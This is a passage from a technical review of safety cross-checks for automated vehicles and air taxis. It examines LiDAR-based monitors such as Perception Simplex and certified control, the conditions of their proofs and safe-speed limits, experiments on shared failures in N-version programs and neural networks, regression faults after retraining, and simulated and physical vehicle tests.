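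*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Pan, Nenchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design that does not compare the two channels. A separate LiDAR channel monitors the corridor the car is about to drive through and brakes for any object there once a stop becomes urgent, whether or not the main channel has detected it. The software traces the car's four corners along the planned path and makes the corridor wide enough to contain the whole area the body will sweep over. On a tight bend, a cruder corridor can be too narrow at its outer edge and too wide elsewhere, where it includes kerbs and parked cars. In simulations with an obstacle at the outer edge, only this one of the three corridor shapes led to detection and a timely stop in every case.

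Both designs take the planned path from the main system. If the car leaves that path, for example because of ice, either design may check the wrong piece of road.

### Conditions of the proof

The detectability model assumes that every beam that meets a solid surface within range returns a reading from the first surface it meets. Dust, smoke, fog and rain can prevent this. So can surfaces that absorb the light, let it through or reflect it elsewhere, such as very black paint, glass and polished metal. The proof also assumes that nobody is deliberately deceiving the sensor.

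The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. A sensor that takes a reading every ψ degrees leaves a gap of about ψDπ/180 between neighbouring beams at distance D. For Waymo's sensor, with a reading every 0.136°, the gap is 18 cm at 75 metres. The sensor that Bansal and colleagues used in their simulations takes one reading per degree, so the gap is 37 cm at 21 metres. A signpost is narrower than that, and the visible part of a child behind a parked car may be too.

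At least one beam must also hit the road in front of the obstacle, because the algorithm needs a road point to start from. Waymo's lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres from the sensor, and the simulated sensor's lowest beam reaches it at 3.9 metres. If an obstacle is closer than this, the algorithm may mistake the obstacle's lowest point for road. Cars in a queue are often this close, and about 5% of the labelled objects in the Waymo scenes examined were too near for the proof to apply. The designers suggest adding sensors lower on the car. Without them, a car stopping just short of an obstacle must keep braking through the last few metres without guaranteed detection.

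Some of these conditions, such as clear air and a wide enough visible surface, tend to fail when the network does. They may therefore hold less often when the network has missed something than they do in ordinary driving.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacle points from road points. The full algorithm, which Perception Simplex runs, then groups the points into objects, filters out noise and draws a box around each object. These later steps reduce false alarms, but a filter that discards small groups of points could also discard a real obstacle that the earlier step had found. The proof does not rule this out, and it sets no limit on the number of false alarms. It is also a proof about the algorithm on paper. The designers call the algorithm verifiable because engineers could analyse and verify it completely, but this does not mean that anyone has verified the running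 code.

### The speed at which the guarantee holds

A guaranteed detection prevents a crash only if the car is slow enough to stop in the remaining distance. Let v be the car's speed, a its deceleration, L the delay between the sensor reading and the start of braking, and D the distance available for stopping. The car travels vL during the delay and v²/(2a) while braking. At the highest safe speed, these use up the whole distance:

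D = vL + v²/(2a).

Multiplying by 2a and rearranging gives v² + 2aLv − 2aD = 0. The positive solution is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In their simulated example, Bansal and colleagues assume a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 seconds and an obstacle 0.75 metres high, representing the back of a sedan. They calculate a safe speed of 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. At this speed, the formula gives a stopping distance of about 21.1 metres, made up of 0.18 metres for the delay and 20.91 metres for braking. With their safety margin of 0.1 metres, the detector must be guaranteed to find the obstacle at 21.2 metres.

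The simulated LiDAR has a range of 100 metres, but its 32 lasers are too far apart to guarantee detection of such a low obstacle from much more than 21 metres away. If detection were guaranteed at the full 100 metres, the safe speed would be 139 km/h. More closely spaced lasers would therefore raise the speed limit, but a longer range alone would not.

Bad weather can make range the limiting factor. The power of a laser beam falls with distance R as e^(−σR), where σ measures how strongly the air weakens the light. If the sensor needs the same minimum power in all weather, its range is inversely proportional to σ. The designers use typical values of 0.1 for clear air, 1 for haze and 10 for dense fog, so the range in haze is a tenth of that in clear air, and the range in fog is a hundredth.

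| Case | Distance at which detection is certain | Safe speed from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air, published values | 21.2 m | 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) |
| Clear air, measured worst-case delay | 21.2 m | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |
| Haze | 10 m | 12.1 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Dense fog | 1 m | 3.6 m/s (13 km/h), but the proof does not apply |

Haze cuts the sensor's range by 90% but the safe speed by only about a third, partly because the car was not using most of the range and partly because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The figure for fog is unproven. The simulated sensor is 2.3 metres above the road, so a pulse with a range of 1 metre cannot reach the road, and the algorithm has no road point to start from. The highest speed that the theorem guarantees to be safe in dense fog is therefore zero.

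The designers call the weather calculation a rule of thumb. It probably overstates the loss of range, because it treats absorption by the air as the only limit on the sensor even in clear weather, when weak reflections from distant surfaces matter much more. To use any such rule, the car must also know its current range, and the designers leave measuring it to others.

The assumed delay of 10 milliseconds is shorter than the worst measured delay. Obstacle detection took up to 38.4 milliseconds and the decision to brake up to 9.8, for a total of 48.2 milliseconds if both worst cases coincide. With that delay, the safe speed drops by less than 2%, to 17.4 m/s. But a car travelling at the published limit would need about 0.6 metres more to stop than it has, and would hit the obstacle at roughly 11 km/h. The measurements also exclude time spent waiting for sensor data. Adding a tenth of a second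 for a full turn of a typical LiDAR lowers the limit to 16.7 m/s.

The limit on speed also depends on the distance error and the braking. At 21 metres, the designers tolerated an error of nearly 1.2 metres on the Waymo recordings, far more than the margin of 0.1 metres. Subtracting 1.2 metres instead gives a limit of 17.3 m/s. If a wet road reduced the deceleration from 7.5 to 4 m/s², the limit would fall much further, to 12.9 m/s (47 km/h).

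A more serious restriction is that the theorem covers only obstacles that stand still or move away from the car. Stopping from 17.71 m/s takes 2.4 seconds. In that time, a cyclist riding towards the car at 5 m/s covers 12 metres, more than half the stopping distance. The theorem also doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out 10 metres ahead, because the path was clear while the car still had room to stop. In such cases the check may still reduce the impact speed, but it is not guaranteed to prevent a collision.

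### Evidence supplied by the main channel

Chow, Richmond and colleagues, in *Certified Control*, doubt that a monitor with its own simplified perception can ever be enough. They want a monitor to be verifiable (small enough for a formal proof), honest (intervening only when there is a real danger) and sound (preventing collisions in a wide range of typical conditions). They argue that a monitor needs sophisticated perception to be both honest and sound, and that this makes it too complex to verify.

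Snow illustrates the problem because snowflakes reflect laser pulses. A simple monitor that brakes only when at least 10% of its points are dangerously close can miss a motorcycle that fills less than 10% of the view. With a much lower threshold, snowflakes alone can stop the car on an empty road. Filtering out the snow would help, but the filter would probably make the monitor unverifiable. Perception Simplex fits this argument quite well, since the noise filtering that helps it avoid needless braking is one of the steps its proof leaves out.

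The researchers, most of them at MIT, propose giving the hard work to the main channel. Before each action, it must provide a certificate, which is a set of sensor readings showing that the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the main channel can choose which readings to include but cannot fabricate them. A small monitor then checks the certificate, which is much easier than producing it, as in Sha's sorting example.

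For the vehicle to continue straight ahead, the main channel must submit a certificate made up of LiDAR points beyond the stopping distance. Each point is evidence that a pulse travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points span the lane in width and height, that every row of lasers crossing the lane is represented, and that no horizontal gap is too large. With the researchers' chosen gap limit, a valid certificate rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 cm wide at 96 metres, which is the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At the longer distance, it rules out a car but not a motorcycle.

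Chow and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the monitor accepted certificates from which the main channel had removed the confetti points. When they made the main channel wrongly filter out plastic cables that represented fallen branches, the certificate had gaps and the monitor rejected it. The monitor had 82 lines of code, while the part of the controller that produced the certificate had 2,231, even without any machine learning.

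Certified control treats missing lidar readings differently from Perception Simplex. If a very black car absorbs every pulse, Perception Simplex's depth-clustering algorithm gets no points from it and raises no alarm. In certified control, the same car leaves a gap in the certificate, so the monitor blocks the action, which at worst causes a needless stop. Glass remains a problem for both, because a pulse can pass through a pane and return from something behind it.

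Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, in *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, turn this into a general rule that only the presence of readings, never their absence, counts as evidence. In their version, the main channel divides the LiDAR points into objects and road surface. The monitor then makes five checks:

- The points of each object lie close together.
- They move at compatible velocities.
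- Every cell of a grid in front of the car contains a point.
- Points labelled as road are at ground level.
- No object is within the stopping distance.

The first two checks can reveal that the network has merged two objects, such as a pedestrian and a car, which a bare existence check would miss. But the grid check weakens the general rule, because sky and anything out of range must appear in the certificate as points at infinite distance, and a surface that returns no light could give the same sensor reading. Guajardo and colleagues also note that their checks do not yet handle sensor noise or missing points, and cannot detect when the main channel has split one object into several.

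Certificates can also cover more than solid obstacles. For lane markings, Chow and colleagues have the main channel submit a camera image and its inferred lane lines. The monitor tests whether the lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the image. A further version uses LiDAR points to test whether the lines lie on the ground, since a streak of sunlight on a concrete barrier can look like a lane line. The researchers consider this evidence weaker than the obstacle certificate because lane markings are a social convention, not a physical barrier. Faded paint and cars standing on the lines made the check fail.

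"Certified Control" has no theorem like the one on safe speed. It describes its monitor as potentially verifiable but does not include a proof of the monitor's code. Its LiDAR certificate also lacks an independent sensor, because both channels rely on the same signed readings. The main channel chooses the evidence, so a poor choice can stop the car on a clear road.

### Landing an air taxi

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) adapts Perception Simplex to an aircraft that descends vertically. The LiDAR is on the underside, and the aircraft stops its descent and hovers in situations where a car would brake to a halt.

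The changed geometry requires a new detectability model. The new model is a simpler and more cautious rule that guarantees detection if each dimension of the obstacle's surface is at least twice the largest gap between neighbouring beams. If the beams are at most 1° apart, an obstacle 1 metre across meets this condition up to 28.6 metres away.

Depth clustering fails to detect an obstacle directly below the aircraft because it assumes that its lowest beam hits the ground. The researchers therefore added a separate check, which compares the distance measured by the downward beam with the expected distance to the ground, calculated from the altitudes of the aircraft and the landing site. If the measured distance is much shorter, something is on the site. The proof for cars would not have revealed this gap, because it assumes that the starting point is on the ground.

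The other change is to estimate the available deceleration during flight, using the lowest value from a recent period, instead of fixing it in advance. A fixed value has to allow for the worst case, which the researchers took to be a wind of 6 m/s, a full load and two failed engines, and this limits it to 1.34 m/s². In simulations with a lighter wind, the estimate averaged 4.25 m/s², which allows a descent about 1.8 times as fast from the same detection distance. Landing from 100 metres took 34% less time.

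The faster descent weakens the guarantee. If an engine fails suddenly, the system lowers the speed limit at once, but the aircraft needs time to slow down. Until it does, it may be unable to stop for an obstacle that appears at the edge of the guaranteed range. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this temporary unsafe state and point out that a collision would also require an obstacle to be there at that moment. Their simulations had no main channel and treated every obstacle as one that the network had missed, so they tested detection and stopping but not the comparison between two channels.

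### Using learned outputs in the check

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it can brake for an object that is safely in the next lane. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal and colleagues ask when a check channel may use information from the network it checks. Safety standards normally forbid this, because an error in the network could then disable the check.

Their answer uses a diagram of the software in which an arrow from one function to another means errors can spread in that direction. The check on obstacle detection may use the output of another learned function, such as lane detection, if no chain of arrows leads from either function to the other. The check must not use anything the obstacle detector depends on, because a single error there could affect both the detector and its check. The researchers leave the use of functions that depend on the obstacle detector to later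 work.

With lane information, the check brakes fully for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and does not respond to obstacles elsewhere. By the theorem, this is as safe as Perception Simplex when only obstacle detection has failed. If lane detection is also wrong, the check may place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake.

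A second theorem compares the risks when both functions have failed. Suppose a lane error leads to an unsafe plan half the time, an unchecked obstacle error does the same, and a lane error also disables the check half the time. The probability of an unsafe plan is then 0.75 with no check, 0.5 with Perception Simplex and 0.625 with the new design. In this example, using the network's lanes halves the benefit of the check.

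How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together, which the theorems do not address. Two functions can satisfy the diagram's rule about arrows and still share a camera or the early layers of a network, so low sun could make both fail. In the researchers' test system, one learned driving model supplies both the obstacles and the lanes. Independence in the diagram therefore does not guarantee the statistical independence that would make joint failures rare.

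*Synergistic Simplex* also lets the check send the position of a missed obstacle to the main channel and request a new plan before braking. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the check, and otherwise brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove, case by case, that the chosen action is always safe. The proof is simple because it assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action and that a safe fallback always exists. Their application to cars also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles, and they describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

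## Laboratory experiments on shared errors

Two channels that look separate on a diagram can still fail on the same inputs. Researchers can't work out how often this happens from theory alone, so they have to build several channels for one task, run them on the same inputs and count the joint failures. Computer scientists did this with ordinary programs decades before Gottschalk and colleagues did it with neural networks. The older experiments are still valuable because many of the programs failed less than once in a thousand runs, while even the best networks were wrong on about one image in ten.

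### Twenty-seven versions of one program

By the 1980s, engineers were using N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program and a computer compares the results. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways used two programs that turned the signals red if their results differed. The expected gain in safety depended on the programs failing independently.

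In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program that decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile. For every input, the program had to produce 241 yes-or-no results, and any difference from the results of a trusted reference program counted as a failure. Before accepting a program, they ran it on 200 random inputs, using a different set for each program because a common set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

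They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of those inputs.

The value of a cross-check depends on how often the second program fails when the first has failed, which can be calculated from the published counts. An average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and an average pair failed together on about 13. So when one program failed, the other also failed just under 2% of the time, compared with 0.05% if failures had been independent. Joint failure was therefore about 50 times rarer than failure of a single program. This is a large gain, but with independent failures it would have been nearly 2,000-fold.

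About half of the 45 faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results in borderline cases when a computer rounds numbers. Yet this shared mistake made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Other joint failures came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. Engineers therefore can't judge whether two channels will fail together just by checking their designs for common mistakes.

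Working at different universities and having more experience did little to prevent shared faults. In the researchers' first analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. The student with the most real-time programming experience, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as others.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA computer scientist who promoted N-version programming, and several of his former students criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics called the programming process casual, the task too small and the 200 acceptance tests too few. They argued that UCLA's more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. In the critics' own experiment, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a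 different language, and only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. Their own specification was six pages long and let the students choose the algorithms. Once testing had removed most of the faults from the UCLA programs, identical faults made up a larger share of those that remained, and the next five faults found included one identical pair.

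Replication is better evidence than either side's arguments about method. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) reports an experiment by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics. The group ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also had to reject the assumption that the programs failed independently. An average program failed on 0.6% of inputs, while a majority vote of three failed on 0.02%, a 30-fold improvement.

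One criticism that does matter for cross-checks came from Mark Joseph, a former student of Avizienis. He objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only when several programs make similar errors, whereas Knight and Leveson had counted every joint failure. They answered that a system which produces no result has also failed. That is true of a system that must keep working, such as an aircraft's flight controls. But a car can often stop, and if two channels are wrong in different ways, their disagreement is a reason to do so. For a system that can stop, counting every joint failure overstates how many errors a comparison would miss.

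Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming was useless. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently at the extremely low failure rates the most critical systems need.

### Thousands of competition programs

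A single specification might have been unrepresentative. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (Van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) avoided this problem by using programs from the Online Judge, a website where people worldwide submit solutions to programming puzzles. It analysed 36,123 programs for one puzzle, and then 89,402 programs for 60 puzzles.

In the main puzzle, the program receives two whole numbers. Starting from every number between them, it repeatedly halves the number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, until it reaches 1. It must report the length of the longest chain. Van der Meulen's doctoral thesis, *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2008), which contains the joint work with Revilla, lists the faults in each programmer's first usable attempt. The puzzle did not say which of the two numbers would be larger, but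 about a third of the programmers overlooked the possibility that it might be the first. That was thousands of people, most of whom had presumably never met.

The researchers calculated how often two randomly chosen programs would fail together. They then repeated the calculation while gradually removing the worst programs from the pool, to see how the gain from a second program changes as programs improve. Poor programs failed almost independently. As the programs got better, their remaining faults overlapped more, and the gain levelled off at about 100-fold. For pools with an average failure rate between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the gain averaged 135-fold, whereas independent failures would have given between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold.

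Individual puzzles differed widely from the average. In one, the most reliable of the faulty programs all failed on the same input, the number 9375, so a second program of that quality added nothing. Using different programming languages helped only slightly. Pairing a program in C with one in Pascal increased the gain by about 13%, even though Pascal programmers made far fewer mistakes in loops.

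Bloomfield and colleagues summarize both sets of experiments as showing that a second version makes failure 10 to 100 times less likely on average. This means that the second version catches 90% to 99% of the first one's failures.

Students and puzzle enthusiasts may not resemble professional engineers. Van der Meulen describes two comparisons of commercial software, one more reassuring than the other. Ilir Gashi studied bug reports for four database products and found very few bugs that affected more than one of them, and none that caused failures in more than two. Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave the same data to nine commercial packages for processing seismic measurements. The results sometimes differed in the first or second decimal place, entirely because of software errors. Van der Meulen notes that neither study yields a figure for the gain in reliability.

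Language models have recently revived interest in the method by making extra versions easy to write, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Assuming that these versions fail independently is no safer than it is for human-written ones, since versions written by one model come from the same training.

### Simple checks instead of second programs

In all these experiments, the second program did the whole task. A simple cross-check does only an easy part of it, and van der Meulen's thesis includes an experiment on this arrangement too. The main program had to turn a string of letters into a palindrome by adding as few letters as possible, and report how many it had added. Other programmers wrote checkers, which tested simple properties of the output:

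- It reads the same forwards and backwards.
- It contains the original letters in their original order.
- Its length equals that of the original string plus the reported number of added letters.

Van der Meulen combined 196 main programs with 118 checkers and ran them on 10,000 strings. Most individual checks reduced undetected failures by a factor of one to three. Applying all the checks together reduced them by a factor of about three on average, and about ten at best. For main programs that failed on 0.1% to 1% of strings, a complete second program reduced undetected failures by a factor of 25 to 100.

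| Type of check | Reduction in undetected failures | Equivalent coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One simple check | 1- to 3-fold in most cases | 0 to 67% |
| All simple checks together | about 3-fold on average | about 67% |
| A complete second program | 25- to 100-fold | 96% to 99% |

The checks' limited scope explains much of the difference. The most common fault in the main programs was adding more letters than necessary. The output was still a real palindrome with the right letters and a consistent length, so it passed every check, and programming the checkers better could not have helped. One program, however, often left out the palindrome, and every check caught all of its failures. Van der Meulen concludes that it is fairly random whether a check matches the faults programmers make.

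The checkers also had faults, and some of these were linked to faults in the main programs. Several checkers failed when the text contained control characters, which are invisible codes that a correct program never outputs. Some faulty main programs did output them, so these checkers worked on normal results but failed on the kind of malfunction they were meant to catch. Even so, the average checker reduced undetected failures by nearly as much as a perfect one would have. The checkers' scope therefore mattered more than their quality in this experiment, as in the invented example of an obstacle check that finds 99% of the obstacles within its scope.

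Checks designed for a particular system can do better. Van der Meulen cites a 1988 experiment by Anderson and colleagues on a command-and-control system built by professional programmers. They added tests to check each result and spare routines to take over if a result failed. These measures masked 74% of the system's failures.

### Neural networks trained on the same task

Gottschalk and colleagues measured shared errors between small image classifiers. They used the 26 letters from EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and CIFAR10, a collection of tiny colour photographs of animals and machines in ten classes. They trained pairs of networks, varying whether the two had the same training images, architecture, and method of choosing the random numbers that training starts from. They repeated every combination ten times.

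Using separate training images accounted for almost all of the improvement. Changing the architecture or the starting method made hardly any difference. Even when all three differed, the error correlation fell only from 0.71 to 0.58 on the letters and from 0.73 to 0.65 on the photographs.

To convert a correlation into coverage, we need the full formula, because these networks fail too often for the approximation ρ + p to be accurate. If both networks have the same failure probability p, the probability that one is wrong when the other is wrong is

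p + ρ(1 − p).

For letters with everything different, p is 0.104 and ρ is 0.58, so the probability that the second network is wrong when the first is wrong is 0.104 + 0.58 × 0.896 = 0.62. The second network is therefore right in about 38% of the cases that the first gets wrong. If their errors were independent, it would be right in about 90% of those cases, the same as its ordinary accuracy.

| Images | Data, architecture and starting method | Error correlation | Average accuracy | Second network right when the first is wrong |
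|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | all the same | 0.71 | 91% | 26% |
| Letters | all different | 0.58 | 90% | 38% |
| Photographs | all the same | 0.73 | 72% | 20% |
| Photographs | all different | 0.65 | 66% | 23% |

Comparing the two outputs can catch somewhat more errors than the last column suggests, because two wrong answers may differ. If one network reads an untidy "g" as a "q" and the other reads it as a "y", they disagree and the system can raise an alarm. Bloomfield and colleagues mention studies from the late 1990s which noted that the benefit of diversity in character recognition depends on whether simultaneous errors are identical. A check that only detects whether an obstacle exists lacks this advantage, because it has two possible outputs and two channels that both miss the obstacle will agree.

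Comparison also causes false alarms. Out of 1,000 letters, the first of two differently trained networks misreads about 104, and the second reads about 39 of these correctly. Since the networks are equally accurate, the second also misreads about 39 letters that the first reads correctly, and each of these causes a false alarm.

The researchers then sorted the images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty. Networks that differed in all three respects had an error correlation of about 0.25 in the most uncertain group and close to 1 in the most confident group. When both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Some of these cases may be errors in the labels. If they are not, disagreement between networks mainly reveals mistakes on images where the networks were already uncertain, and misses the confident mistakes, for which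 a warning would be most useful.

### Training networks to make different errors

Separate training did not make the networks independent, so Gottschalk and colleagues trained two networks together and added a penalty whenever one gave a high probability to a wrong answer that the other had chosen. A very strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but it also cut the average accuracy on letters from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty worked best. It gave a correlation of about 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer from 93.5% to almost 94.5%.

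Five ordinarily trained networks still shared many errors. Each was wrong on about 9% of the letters, and all five were wrong together on about 4%. If their errors had been independent, all five would have been wrong on about six letters in a million. Training the networks for independence lowered the rate at which all five were wrong to 3% at best. When the researchers further increased the penalty used in this training, one network's accuracy fell to 39%.

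A different penalty, aimed directly at the correlation, made the correlation negative but improved the combined results less than the original penalty did. Low correlation is therefore a poor target in itself, because a network can reach it by making additional mistakes of its own.

Giving the networks different information worked better. The researchers took three-dimensional versions of handwritten digits from the 3D-MNIST dataset, rotated each to five angles, flattened the results into pictures, and trained one network on each angle. The average error correlation was 0.24, compared with 0.67 for five networks that read the same pictures of letters. The individual networks were less accurate, at about 75%. By the same formula, a second network was right on about 57% of the digits that the first got wrong. All five were wrong together on about 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if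 their errors were independent.

Training these networks for independence brought no further benefit. Their different views had already made their errors less correlated than any penalty had, which supports using different sensors. Even so, Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the lowest correlations they observed would reduce the test data needed to demonstrate safety by at most a factor of ten.

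### From rotated digits to real sensors

Gottschalk and colleagues say that their findings do not apply directly to cameras, LiDAR and radar. The five views of a digit all came from one clean set of points, so nothing could spoil one view and spare another, as darkness can spoil a camera image but not a LiDAR scan. This is a reason to expect a lower correlation between real sensors. But the data also had no equivalent of fog, which can affect every view at once, and this is a reason to expect a higher correlation. The experiment cannot show which effect is stronger.

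The error rates also differ greatly. A network that is wrong on a quarter of its images makes many ordinary mistakes, and these largely determine the measured correlation. A car's main channel might be dangerously wrong once in 10,000 demands, and those rare errors may overlap more or less than ordinary ones. The overlap did vary with quality among Van der Meulen and Revilla's programs, where poor programs failed nearly independently but good ones did not.

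The tasks differ as well. Gottschalk and colleagues' networks all classified an object that was always in the picture. None had to find an object in a scene, and none was paired with a classical routine that measures distance. The 38% figure is therefore evidence against assuming that separately trained networks are independent, but not an estimate of the coverage of a LiDAR check.

### Errors that appear after retraining

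Coverage measured with one version of a network may not hold for the next. In the retraining experiment described earlier, part of the TIGARS project on the safety of self-driving vehicles, accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But of the 170,603 test sessions, the retrained network got 784 wrong that the earlier version had got right. Bloomfield and colleagues call these new errors regression faults, after the software engineers' term for a repair that breaks something else.

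The 784 cases are less than 0.5% of the test set but nearly half of the errors that remained after retraining. The accuracy figures imply about 3,900 errors before retraining and 1,700 afterwards. Retraining therefore corrected about 3,000 of the original errors, left about 920, and introduced the 784 new ones.

Suppose a separate check had caught 90% of the old network's errors and still catches 90% of the 920 that remain. The earlier measurement didn't include the 784 new errors, so the check's overall coverage could now be anywhere from about 49%, if it catches none of them, to about 95%, if it catches them all.

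The developers could easily miss such a fall. The network's accuracy has improved, the check's code is unchanged, and the check detects as many obstacles as before. It also raises fewer alarms, as expected with a better network. To find the problem, the developers would have to compare the two versions of the network case by case and run the check on the cases that only the new version gets wrong. Such cases are rare in a good perception system, so collecting enough of them could take a lot of labelled driving data.

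Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, advise developers to check after retraining that regression faults have not created new sources of failure, even if average performance has improved. The TIGARS researchers also found regression faults in groups of networks that decide together. Retraining improved the groups on average, but the researchers knew of no theory guaranteeing that the benefits will outweigh the new faults.

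## Tests of cross-checks on recorded, simulated and physical vehicles

None of the laboratory experiments ran a LiDAR obstacle check alongside a working perception network. Tests with vehicles come closer, but each leaves out part of that setup. Perception Simplex reports the most detailed tests, which ran its LiDAR routine on recordings from Waymo's cars and then ran the whole system in a simulator.

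### Zero misses on Waymo's recordings

Bansal and colleagues randomly chose 16 clear-weather scenes from the 202 in the validation set of Waymo's public data. The scenes included light and heavy traffic, residential streets with pedestrians, city streets and highways. They compared the LiDAR routine's output with the labelled objects and narrowed the count in steps.

| Step | Obstacles |
|---|---|
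| All labelled vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects | 98,224 |
| Left after removing those too close for the proof to apply | 93,030 |
| Of these, posing a risk of collision | 7,565 |
| Matched automatically by a detection | 7,402 |
| Candidate misses | 163 |
| Candidates explained by a wrong label | 153 |
| Candidates explained by a split detection | 10 |
| Misses left | 0 |

The researchers inspected the 163 candidates by eye. In 153 of them, the labelled box was visibly larger than the vehicle or lay to one side of it. In one of these cases, the detection covered 73.5% of the required line, just short of the 75% minimum. The other ten were sightings of a single vehicle in consecutive scans, which the routine had found but split between two boxes.

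These explanations are plausible, but the designers rechecked only the cases that counted against their detector and did not check the 7,402 automatic matches for errors. If all 163 candidates were real misses, the routine would have detected 97.8% of the obstacles instead of 100%.

Even if the 7,565 trials were independent, zero misses would give 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 4 in 10,000, by the rule used earlier for accident-free driving.

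However, most of the trials were repeated sightings of the same vehicles, so they were not independent. At ten scans a second, a car that stays ahead for ten seconds is sighted 100 times, and if the routine detects it in one scan, it will probably do so in the next. If 100 sightings per obstacle were typical, the 7,565 trials would represent only about 76 different obstacles. The upper limit on the share of obstacles missed would then be about 4%, a hundred times higher than if the trials were independent.

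Bansal and colleagues call the result unsurprising, since the theory already guaranteed detection of anything half a metre tall within the sensor's range, and most road users are much taller than that. The test still adds something to the proof, because it also ran the later steps that the proof leaves out, and the noise filter did not discard any of these obstacles. The test had no fog or rain, and it did not count false alarms.

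Most importantly, the test had no main channel. The researchers measured how often the LiDAR routine detects labelled obstacles in general, but coverage depends on how often it detects the ones that a network has missed. To measure coverage, they would have to run a network on the same recordings, collect its dangerous misses and count how many of them the routine finds. Such misses are not hard to find, since CenterPoint had many in the test by Yatbaz and colleagues.

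### Simulated crashes with injected errors

For the second test, Bansal and colleagues connected Perception Simplex to Apollo 5.0, self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and to a driving simulator. Every run used one situation, in which the car approaches another vehicle in its path and has to get past it. The researchers varied the starting speed from 5 to 40 m/s and the starting distance from 10 to 100 metres. They repeated each of the 80 combinations ten times under three arrangements, which makes 2,400 runs:

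- Apollo drove without any check.
- The car braked fully from the first moment, which is the best that any check could achieve.
- Perception Simplex was active, and the researchers removed the obstacle from the network's output.

Only the 800 runs of the last arrangement tested the check. In 300 of them the car started at 5, 10 or 15 m/s, below 17.71 m/s, the highest speed at which the theorem guarantees a safe stop. The outcomes were identical to those with immediate full braking. Some collisions were still possible, because a car at 15 m/s needs 15 metres to stop and cannot avoid an obstacle 10 metres away.

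In the runs that started above the limit, the check allowed more collisions than immediate braking did, but it still stopped the car safely in some runs. The researchers give three reasons for these safe stops. The LiDAR beams sometimes hit the obstacle from beyond the guaranteed distance. Apollo sometimes slowed the car independently of the check. And the LiDAR routine sometimes braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which gave the car extra time to avoid the real one. This last effect makes the check look better than it is, because every run had an obstacle ahead and needless braking could only help.

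The main weakness of this test is that the researchers injected the errors, because they had left the causes of real perception errors outside their study. The vehicle they deleted from the network's output was an ordinary sedan in plain view, which a simulated LiDAR detects easily. Popov and Strigini's warning about injected faults applies here, because the obstacles that a real network misses may also be harder for LiDAR to detect. The simulation shows that the software compares the channels and brakes in time when the LiDAR routine has found the obstacle, but not how often the routine finds obstacles that a network has missed.

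Bansal and colleagues also ran a case without injected errors, in which an obstacle stood in the next lane. With the check, the car braked somewhat more than it would have under Apollo alone, but the false alarms were brief and had little effect on its speed. One case is not enough to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### A golf cart in a test room

In the TIGARS project, Bloomfield and colleagues tested physical equipment for a golf cart that controlled its own speed. The YOLO network recognised people and vehicles in the camera images, and a stereo camera measured how far away they were. A LiDAR monitor was supposed to detect objects in the camera's blind spot and override the controls if one came too close.

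The testers placed the cart on rollers in a small room and stood printed panels in front of it. YOLO often classified a panel showing the back of a car as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. A check like the one in Perception Simplex would not have flagged this error, since the network had detected an object in the right place and only misclassified it. The golf cart's monitor might have helped, because it uses only distance.

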